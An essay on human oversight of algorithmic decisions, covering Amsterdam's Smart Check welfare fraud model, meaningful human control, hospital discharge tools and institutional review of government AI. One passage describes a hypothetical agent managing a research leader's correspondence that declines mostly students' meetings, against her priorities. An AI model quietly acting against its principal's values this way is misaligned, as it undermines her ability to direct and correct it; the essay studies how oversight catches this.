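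The team then had to define "fair" in numbers. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' audit of the model, shows that the definition determined which group appeared to be treated worse. Out of every 100 non-Dutch applicants in the data, the first version flagged about 53, 18 of them wrongly. Out of every 100 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 35, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch (40% versus 33%). Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, no adjustment can close every such gap at once.

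In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts rechecked each application it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The team also tested the city's own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

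The developers tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in its training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap between nationalities almost vanished. However, the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened.

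In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was barely more likely than the old process to pick applications that merited one. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

The auditors could explain why the model flagged too many people. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had found something, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold was therefore too low for ordinary applicants, and raising it would have been easy. The auditors could not explain why the bias had reversed.

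The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Even on this account, Amsterdam could not show that Smart Check did not discriminate. One reason the accounts disagree may be that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, this meant the city could no longer compare the two directly. The auditors also worked from totals that the city calculated, because privacy law prevented them from seeing individual records.

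The project failed because it did not meet that condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whose values, and who can say no

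The Participation Council won changes to the model but not the decision it had asked for. This is the danger of consultation, because people who oppose a project can end up improving it. Elected politicians had even less influence at first. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, told reporters that councillors heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Friedman and her co-authors concede that values may conflict with money and power. In that case, they offer an alternative design, which gives citizens and staff a better argument when someone claims that only one option is reasonable, but the other side can still ignore that argument.

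Leaving out the people affected would be worse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who do not receive benefits systematically overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers reward them for realistic estimates. A design team that tries to imagine claimants' views will therefore probably get them wrong. The same research found that offering a right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly. Full consultation takes a lot of work, and the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* suggests that a smaller group could set the values if it keeps a proper record of its choices. Outsiders can use the record to criticise those choices later, but it cannot give the group knowledge its members lacked.

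Consultation also leaves designers without a way to choose between conflicting values when no design satisfies everyone. Friedman and her co-authors recommend discussion among stakeholders but give no principle for ranking what those stakeholders want. Brey (2009) places the method within computer science, not ethics, which helps explain the omission. Adopting a moral theory may not fill this gap. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) found that different ethical theories draw attention to different aspects of the same technology, and recommended using several. That would give designers a fuller list of values but also more conflicts to settle.

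The best reply is that somebody settles these conflicts in every system, openly or not. Amsterdam chose one definition of fairness over others. Because it disclosed both the choice and the model, outsiders could show how the choice disadvantaged parents. The parents whom the Dutch tax authorities accused of childcare-benefit fraud had nothing comparable to examine. Designing around human values can therefore make a value judgment contestable, even if it cannot show that the judgment was right.

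A harder problem is whether a process for designing systems can ever conclude that there should be no system. The founders are aware of this, and quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained that people had stopped asking "Do we need these things?" Yet the steps they recommend all lead towards some design, and allow designers to start from a technology as readily as from a value. Amsterdam started from fraud detection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and urged it to stop, asked why it did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A team that started from claimants' well-being could well have considered that option first.

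Smart Check did end in a refusal, 20 months after the Participation Council called for one. The refusal depended on a pilot with a condition that the model could fail, and on an alderman who would have had to defend the result in public. Neither is a standard part of value-sensitive design, though an agency could easily add both by writing down, before work begins, which findings would end the project.

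When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told reporters that many of the objections to the model apply equally to caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

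## The case for meaningful human control across the whole system

Amsterdam tested its fraud model and its caseworkers separately and found bias in both. Advocates of meaningful human control would judge the model, the caseworkers and the rules they follow as a single system. They hold that this system should respond to moral reasons and that someone should be able to answer for its outcomes. Having a reviewer at the end of the process is one way to provide that control, but it sometimes works poorly.

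### From weapons to hospitals and benefits offices

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. Critics feared that these weapons would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. They also feared a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In reply, the campaign group Article 36 proposed the principle that humans should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed. But *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of what "meaningful" meant, so lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules or designs from the principle.

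The two philosophers supplied a theory that they intended for civilian as well as military use, because healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Their method came from value-sensitive design. Other researchers soon applied the idea to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) worked through an example in which software scores job candidates' video interviews and only candidates who score above the employer's threshold reach the next round. A benefits office that investigates claims above a risk threshold works in much the same way.

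### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

The theory starts from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of "guidance control", which requires the process behind an action to respond to reasons and to be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs his help but be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly made that process their own, so they cannot shift responsibility for the result to the coin.

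Fischer and Ravizza applied guidance control to processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to processes that include software, screens, colleagues and procedures, and turn each of its two parts into a condition the larger system must meet.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts. It draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room while Federer is winning a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The fan returns, sees Federer at match point and switches off, sure that he has won this year's title. Federer does go on to win, but the fan did not know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Similarly, a weapon tracks the presence of children near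 a target only if it would detect them if they were there and would not report them if they were not. It tracks a commander's moral reasons only if different reasons would have led it to act differently.

A good record on past cases does not prove that a system tracks the relevant reasons. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It did well on photographs that fit this pattern but mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf. A fraud model that relies on mismatched addresses could have an equally good record and still wrongly flag a mother whose addresses don't match because she has fled her partner.

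The second condition is tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink. With complex systems, the trace may lead to someone else, such as a designer. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The condition is meant to prevent harm as well as assign blame, because someone who understands both things has the knowledge and the motive to step in early.

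### Why pressing "approve" is not enough

A benefits officer who approves every fraud flag is in the loop, but the system around him can still fail both the tracking and tracing conditions. If the model has no input for domestic violence and the officer never opens the note, the mother's reason for moving cannot affect the outcome, so the system does not track it. Tracing can fail if the officer assumes that the data team has tested the model on such cases, while the data team relies on officers to catch them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

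A system might meet both conditions even if nobody triggers each action. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro held that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. The two philosophers agree with Roorda that the person in control can be far from the effects in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. In practice, a general may not be able to judge everything required, including the weapon's accuracy, its resistance to tampering and its ability to comply with the laws of war.

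They add that designers can make a system easier to control by changing its surroundings. If self-driving cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, a city can give the cars separate lanes. A benefits office could do something similar by paying straightforward claims automatically and sending every claim with a written note to an officer. A named manager who understands the rules, and tests them on difficult cases, would answer for the results. Nobody would approve the straightforward payments. The office might still track more of what matters than one where officers approve every claim without reading it, although it would fail claimants who were too frightened to write a note.

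The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, whose requests tend to come at short notice, and the leader considers supervising students one of her main duties. Checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and checking each one separately would not reveal the problem. The paper therefore recommends that, before the agent starts, she set out its purposes, limits and values and the conditions for handing a case back to her, then revise them after inspecting what it did.

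### A hospital discharge tool

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a useful real case for testing the two conditions. Medical staff use a set of models in their daily work, one of which predicts which patients will leave hospital within 48 hours. This model was 6% to 30% better than staff, depending on the comparison, at distinguishing patients who would leave from those who would stay. Combining its predictions with the staff's could identify 10% to 29% more opportunities to discharge patients.

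Suppose the hospital doctor has such a tool and has admitted the 80-year-old man with pneumonia after all. Four days later he is recovering, and a green alert marks him as likely to go home. The neighbour who has been looking after his wife leaves tomorrow.

**Tracking the facts.** The alert should depend on whether the patient has recovered. But a model trained to predict when patients leave learns when hospitals discharge them, which may not be when they are ready. If a hospital tends to clear beds before the weekend, the model could learn to treat Friday as a sign of readiness. With the real tool, patients who went home with a green alert returned to hospital less often than those who went home without one. This suggests that the alerts reflect medical readiness, though it does not show that using them made discharges safer.

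**Tracking the reasons.** Readmission rates don't measure what happens to the patient's wife. If she falls while he is too weak to help her, he may never return to hospital, and the discharge will count as a success. The hospital could use paired cases to test whether the system takes her dependence on him into account, as the benefits agency could with its files. If it does, staff will arrange care or delay the discharge for a man whose wife depends on him, and send home a man with an identical medical record but no one who depends on him.

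The software does not have to make that distinction itself. A nurse who asks about his home life may be the part of the system that tracks this reason. *Optimizing Hospital Discharge Planning*, a field study, found that planning still depends on individual expertise, ad hoc coordination and whether information arrives in time. If the alert leads a manager to give away the patient's bed before the nurse has spoken to him, the system no longer tracks that reason, even though the software and the nurse are as good as before.

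The doctor knows she will have to answer for the discharge, but she may think green means "safe to go home" when it means "likely to leave soon". The developers know what it means but regard discharge as a clinical decision. Neither meets the tracing condition. The hospital could train the doctor, or appoint a senior clinician who understands the model and accepts responsibility for how wards use it.

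### Whose reasons should the system track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but leaves open whose reasons those are. A ward manager who needs beds may want a patient to leave, while his doctor wants him to stay until someone can look after his wife. The account even allows for meaningful human control with a bad purpose. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it does what she wants, they count it as under meaningful human control. She is then clearly to blame for an unlawful attack. By the same logic, a fraud model that applies a discriminatory risk factor exactly as officials intended could be under their control.

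Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the account confuses motivating reasons with normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that it will rain and a wish to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, so someone who takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because theories of responsibility do. A person with an irresistible addiction, for example, acts on motivating reasons but cannot respond to the normative reasons to stop.

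This reading gives a better answer in the hospital case. The wife's need for care is a reason to delay the discharge whether or not it matters to the manager, so a tool that serves only his wish for empty beds fails the tracking condition. This reading also seems to imply that the commander's weapon fails the condition, contrary to the original account.

But Veluwenkamp himself points out that it creates a new difficulty. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons, which are to do whatever produces the most happiness. If that is right, the reasons a system tracks belong no more to the doctor than to the developer, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible. He considers three responses. Supporters could reject such moral theories, though many people accept them. They could return to motivating reasons, but theories of responsibility would then no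 longer support their view. Or they could let tracing alone decide who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.

Another answer, from Baum and colleagues, is that many reasons come with a role. The doctor has a duty to this patient because she is his doctor, so a system that tracks that duty tracks her reasons in particular. This answer suits hospitals and public agencies, where people have defined roles. But it does not settle what should happen when roles conflict, as the doctor's duty to her patient can conflict with the manager's duty to the patients waiting for a bed. Someone has to decide how much each duty counts before anyone can say whether the system tracks the right reasons.

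### What control means in medicine

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed how writers on health had used the idea up to September 2021. They found 42 relevant publications, of which 28 gave it only one or two paragraphs and only eight mentioned tracking or tracing. Of the 168 passages they analysed, 124 called for control without stating its purpose. They concluded that there was no robust concept of meaningful human control for health, which supports critics who call the idea vague.

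Hille and colleagues propose dividing control into the continuing tasks of enabling, exercising and evaluating it. For the discharge tool, developers and hospital managers would enable control by making the alert understandable and giving staff time to question it. Doctors and nurses would exercise it, perhaps together with patients. Somebody would then have to evaluate whether they had control, but the publications said least about who should do this. Hille and colleagues also warn of a "labelling gap", in which a hospital treats the phrase "meaningful human control" as a seal of approval and stops asking whether it should use the system at all.

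*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) tries to make meaningful human control more substantive by basing it on what Pellegrino called the internal morality of medicine. In his view, medicine is a moral practice whose purpose is the good of the patient. A clinician has to ask what can be wrong, what can be done and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two questions, but the third takes practical wisdom and a relationship with the patient. Meaningful human control, on this account, involves judging whether using a system is appropriate for the particular patient, whereas the EU AI Act mainly covers whether the system is safe to operate.

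The paper derives five requirements from this:

- clinical judgement takes priority over the AI's output
- nothing forces or pressures clinicians to follow the output
- clinicians can trace and understand how the system reached it
- patients know when AI contributes to their care
- clinicians choose which of the available tools to use

The second is the most practical. If radiology software moves to the next image as soon as a doctor agrees, but requires a written justification when she disagrees, it pushes her towards agreement without taking away her right to refuse. The paper argues that disagreeing should be as easy as agreeing. It also accepts that doctors may have a duty to consult an accurate tool, but denies that this duty requires them to defer to it.

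This account is clearer than most of what the 2023 review found, but it differs from the one the two philosophers proposed. They allow for control when nobody is directly operating the system, while this paper puts a clinician at the centre of every decision. A hospital could therefore satisfy one account and violate the other. The paper's argument also does not transfer easily to a benefits office, because it rests on the commitment doctors make to the sick. Benefits officers owe claimants fairness and attention, but their duties come largely from law.

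### Feeling in control

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested how different divisions of work affect people's sense of control. Seven Dutch health professionals played the doctor in a simulated pandemic. In each round they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds and little time. They first worked alone and then tried three arrangements. In the first, software gave advice and the professional decided. In the second, the software left moral dilemmas to the professional and handled the other patients itself, though the professional could change this division. In the third, the software decided everything and the professional could only watch.

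For the second and third arrangements, participants had answered a questionnaire about whether age, sex, profession or having children should affect a patient's priority. The software gave each patient one to three points for the severity of their symptoms, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each preference. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. If a participant favoured medical workers and people under 60, and had no other preferences, a 40-year-old nurse with average symptoms would score 2.5. Without those preferences, she would score 2 and go to a ward.

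The software therefore responded to participants' stated values in a simple way, because different answers would have led to different decisions. Yet none of the participants felt the questionnaire gave them control. All of them found the third arrangement uncomfortable, and they did not feel responsible for its decisions. Five of the seven ranked the advice arrangement first, mainly because they felt they had complete control.

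That feeling is weak evidence of actual control. When the advice differed from their own opinion, many participants took this as a sign to change their decision. The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, but these participants thought it reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". Participants also rarely read the software's explanations, because they had no time. So they felt most in control in an arrangement where they misunderstood the source of the advice, and tracing is supposed to rule out that kind of misunderstanding.

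The study was small and exploratory, and everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the answers. It still gives a reason to doubt that a system meets the tracing condition just because someone set its values in advance. If people who only supervise stop feeling responsible, they may also stop looking for mistakes.

### How much control is enough, and for whom?

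Even a clear definition would leave open how far a system must respond to moral reasons. No system responds to all of them, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that it must respond sufficiently, with a threshold that depends on the setting. Van der Waa and colleagues found hardly any practical measures of control. They suggest measuring people's experience of control, the system's compliance with ethical guidelines and its agreement with the moral values of the people involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) addresses the same problem in partly automated cars by comparing drivers' reports of their control with measurements of how they and the car behave.

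Hospitals could measure tracking more directly with paired cases. Suppose staff and software together plan discharges for 100 pairs of test patients, where the two patients in each pair differ only in whether someone at home depends on them, and the plan changes appropriately in 70 pairs. This result measures how well the system tracks that one reason. It doesn't establish whether 70 is enough, or whether a system that tracks this reason well and the need for pain relief badly is under more human control than a system that does the reverse.

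Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make meaningful human control more usable by naming four properties of a system that has it. The system should have explicit moral limits on where it operates. People and software should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. What the AI does should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are responsible.

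The third property addresses what may be the most serious objection, that tracing can lead to somebody powerless. A junior doctor might take a course on the discharge tool, understand what green means and know that she will have to answer for the discharge, yet be unable to keep a patient in a bed that a manager has already given away. She meets the tracing condition as the philosophers word it, but she is also in a moral crumple zone.

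Patients can be in a similar position. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explaining a decision to the person it affects can make that person appear to satisfy the tracing condition. Someone who learns that a bank refused her a loan for lack of collateral understands the decision a little better but has no more control over it.

The philosophers would probably reply that this misreads them, since they say tracing needs people who are able to prevent harm. They also discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. Frances Kamm argues that the captain, not Jim, is responsible for the threat because he created the choice. On the ward, this means tracing responsibility past the junior doctor to whoever decided that a green alert releases a bed. That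 person can change the rule, but may never have met a patient sent home too early because of it.

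## The case for oversight by institutions instead of individual reviewers

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators should concentrate on the people who choose an algorithm and set the rules for its use. These are the people who decided that a green alert releases a hospital bed, or who bought the fraud model and gave each benefits officer a few minutes per file. In his view, most laws on government use of algorithms instead rely on reviewers to oversee the algorithms, which people mostly do badly, and this shields the officials who should have to defend the system.

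### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green bases this on 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight sets of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal courts and child protection. He finds three approaches, each stricter than the last.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that a person must keep discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The county tells critics that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to investigate. The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh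 all the other relevant information.

### Why Green expects review to fail

Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to avoid. They don't apply to most of the controversial cases, because a person already makes the final decision, and elsewhere an agency can add a reviewer in name only.

Giving that reviewer real discretion may not help, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. They did so in many of the experiments Green cites. He also cites evidence from courts in several parts of the United States, where judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

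He is just as doubtful about "meaningful" review. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. A score can also change people's priorities. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. A benefits officer might therefore read the note about a violent partner and still worry more about fraud than he would have without the flag.

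Oversight by individual reviewers has a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Some evidence supports relying on individual reviewers. Green himself cites a study of Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the model's errors. Bainbridge's point is also weaker when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, such as what a claimant wrote in a note. Green answers that people are unreliable at weighing such facts against a score, so if a fact is essential, the agency should build it into the model or stop using the model. That works for facts an agency can list in advance, such as domestic violence, but some claimants will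 always have circumstances that nobody thought of.

### How review can protect a bad system

Green's second criticism is that requiring review makes people less likely to question the algorithm itself. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning with each score. It was also reassured by judges' discretion, although that discretion did not make COMPAS more accurate. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that never may.

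Individual review also gives an agency someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies chose to use such a tool, which put the officers in a "moral crumple zone" where they took the blame for its errors.

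Even perfect reviewers would not resolve this objection. If officers caught every false match, facial recognition would be more accurate, but people who oppose police surveillance would still oppose its use and would find it harder to persuade others.

### Evidence and approval before use

Green's remedy, institutional oversight, has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify the algorithm in writing. It has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as a ban on police facial recognition. It must then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust, given the stakes. Trust requires rigorous tests for the task in question, and access to the code and training data. Green combines the two assessments like this:

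| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

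If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency has to test them together. It would start with laypeople in a laboratory, because such studies are quick, and then test the staff who would use the system. After launch, it would keep checking, for instance, whether overrides differ by race and whether the algorithm is eroding the moral agency of staff.

In a hypothetical trial, benefits officers working alone judge 85 of 100 test files correctly, the fraud model judges 88 correctly, and officers using the model judge 83 correctly. The model would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but introducing it would make the office's decisions worse. Green's test would reveal the problem before any claimant lost a payment.

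In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on the technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and explains how it took them into account in the final version.

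This scheme's weakness is that it tests algorithms more strictly than the people they would replace. Judges who override risk scores in a biased way may be just as biased without the scores, yet following the table would sometimes leave them to decide alone. Green replies that other rules already constrain officials, and that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping everything else as it was. In practice it may, as when Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured.

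### The same argument in hospitals

Green wrote about government, but *Who's really in the loop* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet* in June, extends the argument to medicine. It describes human review of healthcare AI as "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. One reason it gives is that clinicians work under constraints that leave little room to question an output. Another is that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale.

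Their remaining reason helps Green's case most. A single reviewer may be unable to see harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose the hospital's X-ray software misses pneumonia unusually often in elderly migrant women. A doctor who treats three such patients a year cannot detect the pattern, however carefully she thinks about each one, but a hospital that compares results across thousands of patients might.

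Abulibdeh and colleagues want clinicians to treat AI output as one input among others in their deliberations, and want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. They also propose giving communities part ownership of governance, including the authority to suspend harmful systems. This authority matters because a system can pass every test before launch and fail later.

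They add that constant human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients. This is a good objection to relying on reviewers, but a hospital that cannot spare a doctor to check an output may also be unable to pay for an audit.

### Ethics sinks and the Moral Agency Framework

Schmitz and Bryson also put the responsibility on institutions, though they are more hopeful about AI than Green. They argue that a public bureaucracy has two purposes and that both require staff who are moral agents.

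The first purpose is legitimacy, which comes from faithfully carrying out the laws an elected legislature has passed. In one account, which follows the sociologist Max Weber, officials accept a bargain. They put the duties of their office above their personal convictions, and in return they bear little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The bargain holds because officials care about rewards and penalties. The second purpose is stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term, even when a government turns to extreme policies. Stewardship depends on officials who will question an instruction.

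AI can carry out a government's wishes more faithfully than officials do, which is dangerous because it removes their chance to object. Suppose a minister orders every benefits office to treat foreign claimants as likely fraudsters. If officers assess the claims, some will ask for legal advice, some will object and one may call a journalist. If a central model assesses them, a technician can change it in an afternoon to follow the order.

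Schmitz and Bryson are also concerned about ethics sinks, which are responsibility gaps hidden by treating the AI as if it were the responsible agent. A benefits office creates one if it tells the mother that "the system" refused her payment and that engineers have now corrected it. The explanation sounds complete, so nobody asks who set the threshold or who decided not to test the model on people who had fled their homes.

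They insist that ethics sinks come from design decisions and are not an inevitable result of using AI. An agency can buy software that records who changed what, or software that does not. It can put a named official in charge of the model. It can avoid humanlike interfaces, which encourage people to attribute moral status to a program. Nor is a model's complexity an excuse, because managers cannot see inside their employees' heads either and still judge their work. Their framework has three rules, which Schmitz and Bryson state briefly:

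- keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects
- make sure people can verify that the AI's outputs are correct and appropriate
- introduce AI only where it does not inhibit legitimacy or stewardship

The first rule requires the accountable person to have discretion over the decision as well as something to lose, so an officer who can lose his job but cannot change the outcome does not qualify.

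The second rule is harder to satisfy than they suggest. Their example is software that highlights disputed points in two documents, which an employee can check by reading both. But an officer cannot prove a fraud score wrong from the mother's file, because even if she turns out to be honest, "high risk" may have been a reasonable estimate for claims like hers. Someone has to compare many scores with what investigators later found. The agency therefore has to do much of the checking for predictions, which supports Green's proposal more than it supports individual review.

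### Why an office needs different kinds of officer

The argument about stewardship draws on Zacka's claim that differences among officials correct one another. For *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), Zacka spent eight months as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. On his first day, he had to turn away people who had come without appointments for help with heating costs. When a man with two screaming children shouted at him, Zacka first felt sympathy, then an urge to reassert his authority. Finally he stared blankly, said he was just doing his job and moved on.

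He argues that any of these reactions can harden into a disposition, a settled way of seeing clients and one's own role. The results are the caregiver, the enforcer and the indifferent official, who each focus on one part of the job and lose sight of the rest. The state expects its officials to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful all at once without giving them the resources, so it is a relief to care about only one of these.

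Colleagues with different dispositions help prevent this narrowing. Zacka calls their diversity an "institutional irritant" because it forces officials to notice considerations they would otherwise ignore. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) says the agency's case managers reasoned by comparing new cases with familiar ones. An enforcer might compare the mother's mismatched address with last month's fraud case, until a colleague mentions a woman who had fled her husband.

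In *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies this idea to AI. She argues that AI systems in public administration often act like indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. If one officer in ten habitually overlooks domestic violence, most affected claimants will get a different officer, and a colleague may notice the problem. But if every office relies on a model that makes the same mistake, it affects all of these claimants. Schmitz and Bryson think even indifference may be too optimistic an assumption, because a system might favour its provider's interests.

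One objection to variety among officers is that it makes a claimant's payment depend on who opens her file. Zacka wants each official to stay sensitive to fairness as well as need, and wants managers to keep staff from becoming either extreme or uniform in their dispositions, but some inconsistency would remain. It is also unclear how much a shared model reduces the differences between officers, since a caregiver and an enforcer may respond to the same flag in opposite ways.

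### Who sets the goals and who handles the case

An officer who is free to depart from a system's recommendations can also frustrate a policy that voters chose. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who sets a system's long-term goals and chooses the algorithm, from the practical decision-maker, who handles individual cases. Its example is an employment service whose software recommends help for jobseekers, such as a training course. A minister may want more people from disadvantaged groups to gain qualifications. A caseworker who doesn't know this might give courses only to those most likely to find work, which would defeat the policy even if each decision was sensible on its own.

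The researchers illustrated the problem with a simulation based on 506 housing records, in which a second model stood in for the caseworker. They gave different weights to accuracy and to two measures of fairness, and found that a wide range of weights produced decisions that differed in no more than 1% of cases. They conclude that a caseworker who changes only a few recommendations can replace the minister's values with others. The simulation is weak evidence about real offices, since it involved no caseworkers or jobseekers. The result could also mean, less worryingly, that the choice of weights made little difference to most cases.

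The distinction is still useful for assigning responsibility. Detroit's police chief should answer for adopting facial recognition, and the detective for a careless investigation. The distinction also shows what each of them needs to know. Tschiatschek and colleagues want agencies to explain their goals to caseworkers and set clear limits on what caseworkers may change. Zacka would accept some limits, but he argues that officials cannot settle every conflict between values before someone meets the person concerned.

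### Can institutions do better than reviewers?

Institutions can rubber-stamp systems too. Amsterdam's data protection officer, a city commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check before it failed its pilot. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building stronger rules for government AI, including inventories of systems, impact assessments and human review. He warns that officials can confirm that an assessment took place without learning whether reviewers can scrutinise anything. Green insists on experiments, which is an improvement because an experiment can produce an unwelcome result. But an agency that has already paid for a model has a motive to test it on easy files, so someone outside the agency should choose the test files.

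Many institutions also lack the staff to oversee AI. In the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal and policy expert compared relying on physicians to catch AI errors with taking every soccer player off the field except the goalie. The expert thought hospitals relied on physicians because robust local governance takes so many resources. Other participants said that hospitals lose essential knowledge when the people who maintain a system leave.

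Green concedes that involving the public properly remains an "open challenge", and that agencies and companies often ignore public concerns. When the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked for red lines on some uses of AI. The Commission's proposal banned a few uses, but it classed most of those the organisations had highlighted as "high-risk" and allowed them.

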